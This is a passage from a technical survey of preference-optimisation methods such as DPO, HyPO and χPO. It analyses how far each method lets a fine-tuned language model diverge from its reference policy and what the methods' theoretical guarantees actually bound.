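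Ordinary gradient ascent can end further from the reference policy than the closest policy that always succeeds. Suppose the reference policy gives two correct responses with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and an incorrect one with probability 0.7. The closest successful policy keeps the 2-to-1 ratio between the correct responses and has a reverse KL of 1.2 nats. If the policy is a softmax with one score per response, gradient ascent reinforces the more common correct response faster, and the policy eventually gives only that response, at 1.6 nats. The difference can be much larger for long responses. If the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time but its most likely correct response has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, the closest successful policy is 2.3 nats away and the policy that always gives that response is 50 nats away. Real runs may stop long before the policy settles on a single response.

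The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO with no KL penalty to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. GRPO matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning on the new task, but the model moved less from the original and lost less of its earlier abilities.

On the science questions, they also compared two on-policy methods, GRPO and a simpler version that reinforces correct answers and ignores incorrect ones, with two offline methods, supervised fine-tuning and SimPO. SimPO trains on preference pairs like DPO but has no reference policy in its loss. At equal accuracy, both on-policy methods kept the model much closer to the original than the offline methods did. SimPO is the closest of the four to DPO, but its rejected answers came from a different model, and DPO might have stayed closer to the original.

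On-policy sampling may not be essential to this result. In a small experiment with images of digits, where several labels counted as correct, the team used supervised learning to train a network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions. It forgot even less than the network trained with reinforcement learning. An offline method can therefore keep a model close to its original behaviour if the training data are close to what the model already produces. DPO datasets in which other models wrote both responses don't have that advantage.

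These findings are compatible with *DAPO*'s claim that reasoning models diverge significantly. Shenfeld and colleagues show that on-policy training moves a model less than the alternatives, but this does not limit how far it moves. Small changes also add up over long answers. At 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning diverges by 100 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, and say the behaviour of frontier models remains unknown.

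## Altered versions of DPO that control divergence

A developer can add RLHF's on-policy penalty to DPO without training a reward model. Some researchers have instead kept DPO offline and changed its loss or its reference model. Each change comes with a guarantee, but only some of these guarantees limit reverse KL from the original reference model.

### HyPO: DPO with an on-policy penalty

Song and colleagues begin with an impractical procedure. A developer would discard every policy with a reverse KL above 2R′/β, the bound they proved for RLHF, and then run DPO on the policies that remain. Nobody can search through a policy class like this, so they restate it as an optimisation problem:

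minimise the DPO loss, subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

They then replace the constraint with a penalty:

minimise the DPO loss + λ·KL(π‖π_ref)

They treat the two problems as equivalent for the right λ. A policy that minimises the penalised loss always has the lowest DPO loss of all policies at least as close to the reference. The converse can fail because the DPO loss is not convex in the policy's probabilities. In practice R′ is unknown, so the developer chooses λ directly.

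Song and colleagues call the method Hybrid Preference Optimisation (HyPO). Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs and compute the gradient of the DPO loss.
2. Have the current model write new responses to prompts from the dataset. Nobody labels these responses.
3. Multiply the gradient of each new response's log-probability by its log-ratio, treated as a fixed number. The average of these products is the gradient of reverse KL, as the previous section showed.
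4. Update the weights using both gradients.

The penalty provides a guarantee that ordinary DPO lacks. At the start of training, the penalised loss is log 2, because the divergence is zero. The DPO loss is never negative. If training ends with a penalised loss no higher than it started, then

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ log(2)/λ

At λ = 0.07, the bound is 9.9 nats. It needs no assumptions about preferences, coverage or the network, and doesn't require training to find a minimum. But it limits only the average over prompts, so the divergence on a few prompts could be much larger. A developer who checks the condition from samples can also miss rare responses with enormous log-ratios.

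Song and colleagues prove a different result, about quality. If HyPO satisfies the constraint and its implicit rewards are accurate on average, it needs only local coverage to score well on the RLHF objective. DPO needs global coverage, but local coverage can be almost as demanding (see the section on assumptions).

HyPO was the penalised version of DPO that reduced divergence in the TL;DR measurements. Song and colleagues also tested it on general chat, training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But HyPO requires the model to generate text throughout training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

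### Adding a supervised loss

A change that takes less compute is to add a supervised loss, −α·log π(y|x), on responses from a fixed dataset. If those responses come from π_ref, the average of −log π(y|x) equals forward KL plus a constant. By the argument used for HyPO, forward KL is then at most log(2)/α if the data are unlimited and the total loss is no higher than at the start.

Forward KL does little to discourage text that the reference model would almost never produce. At α = 0.05, the supervised loss would penalise the policy from the first section that adopts C by only 0.035, although that policy's reverse KL is 22.3 nats.

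Developers usually apply the supervised loss to the preferred responses instead, to stop DPO from making them less likely. This keeps the model close to the data, not to π_ref. *Rethinking DPO* points out that at the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part of the gradient on a preferred response is at least ten times as large as the DPO part. The ratio grows as the model learns to order the pairs correctly. If another model wrote the preferred responses, training pulls the policy towards that model.

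Some theorists have proved that the supervised loss prevents overoptimisation, but only for convex policy classes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example in which it fails without convexity. In one version of the example, the reference policy gives four responses the following probabilities:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 |
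| B | 0.5% | 1 |
| C | 0.5% | 0 |
| D | 49% | 0 |

The policy class contains only the ideal optimum for the true rewards and the ideal optimum for the rewards with B and C swapped. The dataset has 100 pairs sampled from the reference policy. About 13% of such datasets contain neither B nor C, and then both policies have the same DPO loss.

If DPO training at β = 0.05 produces the wrong one of the two policies, the model gives the worthless response C 99.5% of the time. A supervised loss doesn't help, because both policies assign the same probabilities to A and D, the only responses in the data.

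Convexity would solve this problem by adding intermediate policies to the class. One of these has implicit rewards that are the averages of the two policies' implicit rewards. It gives A 98% of the time and has the same DPO loss as the other two, so the supervised loss would select it. But a neural network cannot generally represent every such intermediate policy, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* calls the convexity assumption unrealistic for language models.

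### χPO: a penalty on probability ratios

In the same example, the wrong policy has a KL divergence of only 5.2 nats from the reference policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* therefore proposes χ²-Preference Optimisation (χPO), which uses a penalty that grows much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common.

The derivation builds on Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, who extended DPO to other divergences. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let the penalty be β times the average of f(z) over responses from π_ref, where f is a convex function. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

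r(x,y) = β·f′(z) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, as in DPO. For reverse KL, f(z) = z·log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives the DPO loss.

Wang and colleagues require that f′ has no finite value at z = 0. Otherwise the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula doesn't hold for them. Forward KL satisfies this condition, but the χ² divergence, with f(z) = ½(z − 1)², does not. χPO solves the problem by adding reverse KL to the χ² divergence. The derivative of the sum is z + log z, which replaces log z in the DPO loss:

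−log σ( clip[ β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ] )

The clip limits the difference to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max, where true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Once a pair reaches the upper limit, its loss is constant, so it no longer increases the difference. This removes the infinite target that a single label creates in DPO.

The extra z greatly reduces how much more likely a response can become at the ideal optimum. The average of z over responses from π_ref is 1, so at least one response has z ≤ 1 and therefore z + log z ≤ 1. At the optimum, the values of z + log z for any two responses differ by at most R/β. No value can then exceed 1 + R/β. Since z is no larger than z + log z whenever z ≥ 1,

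π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ 1 + R/β

The corresponding limit for DPO's ideal optimum is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000, compared with 11 for the altered version. The one-in-a-million dangerous response in the case for yes could therefore appear at most 11 times in a million, rather than up to 2.2% of the time. The limit on reverse KL also falls, from 10 nats to log 11, or about 2.4 nats.

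This comparison favours χPO somewhat, because the same β buys a stronger penalty. DPO would have the same limit of 11 at β = 0.42. But at that setting, when two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, DPO's optimum favours the better one by only 11 to 1. At β = 0.1, χPO favours it by about 3,000 to 1. χPO can therefore suppress common bad responses while still preventing rare ones from becoming common. (It offers no comparable protection in forward KL, since a response's probability can still fall by a factor of around exp(R/β).)

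### What the χPO theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares the average true reward of the χPO policy with that of any other policy. Let C be the other policy's average ratio to π_ref over its own responses. With the best choice of β, the χPO policy falls short by at most a constant times

V·e^(2R_max)·√(C·log N/n)

with high probability, where n is the number of pairs and N is the number of policies in the class. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that π_ref generated the pairs, and that the class contains the ideal optimum for χPO's penalty. It also assumes that no policy in the class has implicit rewards that differ by more than V, for any two responses.

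The data therefore need to cover only the policy that χPO is compared with. If that policy is the reference policy restricted to its best 10% of responses, C is 10. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

The χ² penalty makes this possible because it grows faster than the error in a policy's average reward. Suppose the learned rewards have a root-mean-square error of e over responses from π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over responses from π is at most e·√C, where C is now the average ratio for π. The χ² penalty is βC/2, up to a constant. After subtracting the penalty, a policy can therefore gain at most e·√C − βC/2 from reward errors, which never exceeds e²/(2β), however large C becomes. The same argument fails for KL, because C can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

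The bound is too loose to guarantee much for a language model. With seven billion 16-bit weights, the number of possible policies, N, is so large that log N is about 8 × 10¹⁰. That is over a million times the number of pairs in a dataset of 60,000, so the bound is far above the largest possible reward.

χPO also doesn't solve the problem of unseen responses by itself. Return to the policy that cuts two equally likely responses from 0.5 to 0.05 each and gives the rest to y₃. Both seen responses have z = 0.1, so their difference is zero and the χPO loss is still log 2. The theorem excludes this policy by assuming that implicit rewards are bounded for every response, including y₃. With that assumption, no ratio exceeds 1 + V/β, but clipping the loss on training pairs doesn't enforce it elsewhere.

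The experiments are more encouraging. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* compares the two methods on TL;DR using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
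| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO's reverse KL was also much lower at the same β. In the first row, the difference in win rate is within the margin of error, so χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and small β, not that it reaches a higher peak. It doesn't remove overoptimisation completely, since its win rate fell to 48.0% after four passes at β = 0.05.

### Is KL the right quantity to bound?

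Even a small reverse KL can't rule out rare but harmful responses, as the section on measurements noted, and a simple bound shows how common they can become. Suppose the reference policy gives some kind of harmful response with probability q, and the trained policy gives it with probability p. Grouping all responses into harmful and harmless ones cannot increase the divergence, and it follows that

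p ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log 2)/log(1/q)

If a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and the divergence is 5 nats, the trained policy can produce it up to 41% of the time. A policy can nearly reach this bound, so a better proof could not lower it much. Even a divergence of 0.15 nats allows a response with a reference probability of one in a billion to appear 1% of the time, ten million times as often as under the reference model.

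Large divergences can also be harmless. If a model learns to open every answer with a greeting that the reference model uses once in 500 million answers, its reverse KL is about 20 nats, even if the rest of each answer is unchanged.

Limiting the KL divergence therefore isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation, which depends on whether the policy has moved to responses on which its learned rewards are wrong. A limit on probability ratios addresses this more directly, because it limits how much more often the policy can give any misjudged response than the reference model does. But the limit has to hold for every response, which sampling can't verify.

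### How much divergence the data can justify

KL can still be useful as a budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large the budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The developer chooses n comparisons without knowing the rewards, and the policy may move B nats from a reference policy that also knows nothing about them. Measured in standard deviations of the reward, the gain is at most

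√(2·min{B, log(1 + 2pn)})

This formula comes from two limits. First, moving B nats from a policy that contains no information about rewards can raise the average reward by at most √(2B) standard deviations. Second, n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some datasets and learned rewards achieve this gain up to a constant factor, with or without noise in the labels.

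The budget should therefore grow like log(pn). For the 93,000 pairs in TL;DR, log(1 + 2pn) is 12.1 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 7.5 nats if 1% are. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats. By this standard, the DPO models that Song and colleagues measured at 45 and 69 nats moved much further from the reference model than their data justified.

That conclusion depends on a very simplified model in which rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. A language model, however, can generalise from one response to similar ones. Some of the divergence in a real model may also be unrelated to reward.

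Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences, then used each one to select or reweight responses sampled from a fixed language model, with best-of-n as the selection method. For the smallest reward model, with noiseless labels, the best achievable gain fitted √(log n) with an R² of 0.992. A formula in log n fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and √n fitted worse, at 0.803. These fits describe the size of the peak gain, not the divergence at which it occurs. They left tests that train the policy itself to future work.

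### Bounded-DPO: a floor under the preferred response

*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO, which addresses DPO's tendency to make preferred responses less likely. In the loss, it replaces π(y_l|x) with a mixture:

m·π(y_l|x) + (1 − m)·π_ref(y_l|x), with m between 0 and 1

Even if the rejected response's probability under the policy falls to zero, its probability under the mixture is still (1 − m)·π_ref(y_l|x). Lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore reduce the loss only by a limited amount, and any further reduction has to come from raising the preferred response's probability.

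The paper proves that, for a dataset with a single pair, if training starts at π_ref and the loss falls at every step, then

π(y_w|x) ≥ (1 − m)·π_ref(y_w|x)

When the loss is at most log 2, the log-ratio of the preferred response is at least as large as that of the mixture. The mixture's log-ratio is at least log(1 − m), so the preferred response's is too. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises above log 2, and this lower bound then no longer applies to that pair.

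This floor doesn't bound KL, because it doesn't constrain the probability of any other response. Suppose the reference policy gives y_w and y_l probabilities of about 0.5 each and a third response, y₃, a probability of 10⁻¹², and that m = 0.5. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.25, 0 and 0.75 has a loss of log 2 and satisfies the floor, but its reverse KL is 20 nats. Further training moves the policy away from the reference in another direction. The paper proves that the policy minimising the loss on a single pair always produces the preferred response. For the 300-token response in an earlier section, this policy has a reverse KL of 300 nats, whatever the value of β.

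### Clipping changes on the training pairs

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies PPO's clipping to offline preference pairs. For each batch, the method saves a snapshot of the model, π_old, and takes several gradient steps. It multiplies each implicit reward in the DPO loss by the ratio π/π_old for that response, and clips the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε = 0.15. A separate penalty on KL from π_ref is meant to limit the total distance.

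They state that if the ratios stay within the clipping range for every response in the dataset, then KL(π‖π_old) is at most ε²/(1 − ε), plus smaller terms. At ε = 0.15, that is about 0.03 nats. However, their proof averages over all responses from π and assumes that the ratio for each one is within the clipping range. The bound is correct if that holds for every possible response, but it doesn't follow if it holds only for the responses in the dataset.

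For example, suppose π_old gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of about 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of 10⁻¹², and the data contain only y₁ and y₂. A policy that gives them 0.425, 0.425 and 0.15 has a ratio of 0.85 on both training responses, so it is within the clipping range. Its KL from π_old is 3.7 nats, about 140 times the stated bound. Real responses have tiny probabilities, so the policy could keep both ratios at exactly 1 while moving almost all its probability elsewhere.

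As in PPO, clipping doesn't pull a ratio back once it has left the range, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it restricts only the change per update. Their KL penalty can't fully make up for this, because the method takes no on-policy samples and so can evaluate the penalty only along responses in the dataset.

Their experiments used 400 training pairs and models of up to 1 billion parameters. With GPT-2 and three steps per batch, the average KL per token was 0.87, compared with 1.13 for DPO. With five steps per batch, the KL exceeded 60 even with clipping. It also reached about 61 when they removed the clipping but kept the penalty. Ordinary DPO has no clipping and stayed near 1, so the clipping seems mainly to control an instability that the method's own ratio weights introduce.

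### Moving the reference model

In iterated or online DPO, the developer trains for one round, collects new preferences on the resulting model's responses, and often makes that model the next reference. The new data help with the problem of unseen responses, because a response that has become common will start to appear in the preference pairs. But when the reference changes, each round's guarantee applies to the distance from a different model.

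When training runs in several rounds, adding up the KL limits for each round doesn't give a limit on how far the final model is from the original. Suppose a response has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the original model, 1% after one round and 50% after two. The reverse KL from the previous model is 0.2 nats in the first round and 1.6 in the second, but the reverse KL between the final model and the original is 13.1 nats.

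Limits on log-ratios do add, as in the previous section's example of resetting the reference under a fixed reward. The reward can also change between rounds, because the log-ratio between the last model and the first is always the sum of the log-ratios for each round. If each of K rounds reaches its ideal optimum with reward range R, then

KL(π_K‖π_ref) ≤ K·R/β

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit after ten rounds is 100 nats. For χPO, the limits on probability ratios multiply across rounds, so after ten rounds the ratio is at most 11¹⁰ and the reverse KL is at most 24 nats.

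A developer can limit the accumulation by keeping part of the original reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies a reference proportional to π_t^a·π_ref^(1−a), where π_t is the latest model and a is between 0 and 1. Each round then keeps a fraction a of the existing log-ratios and adds at most R/β to their range. The total approaches a limit instead of growing forever:

R/β + a·R/β + a²·R/β + … = R/((1 − a)·β)

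At a = 0.9, the reverse KL can never exceed ten times the single-round bound.

The paper proves that when preferences follow a consistent ranking, IPO with a fully updated reference (a = 1) increasingly favours better responses until the policy always gives the best one. It reports similar behaviour for DPO. Partial anchoring prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated when a is close to 1. If preferences are circular, the policy can oscillate indefinitely. Simulations based on human ratings of four responses per prompt showed both patterns, but they iterated the formulas without training language models.

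The table lists what each method guarantees.

| Method | Needs on-policy samples? | What is bounded | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | Yes, unlabelled | Reverse KL, at most log(2)/λ | The penalised loss ends no higher than it started |
| DPO with a supervised loss on responses from π_ref | No | Forward KL, at most log(2)/α | Unlimited data, and the total loss ends no higher than it started |
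| χPO | No | Every ratio π/π_ref, at most 1 + V/β | Implicit rewards differ by at most V for all responses, including unseen ones |
| Bounded-DPO | No | Probability of the preferred response, at least (1 − m) times its reference value | The loss on that pair never exceeds its starting value |
| Proximal Preference Optimisation | No | KL from the latest snapshot, about ε² | Ratios stay within the clipping range for all responses, not only those in the data |
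| DPO with K successive references | Yes, labelled, if each round collects new pairs | Reverse KL from the original model, at most K·R/β | Every round reaches its ideal optimum |
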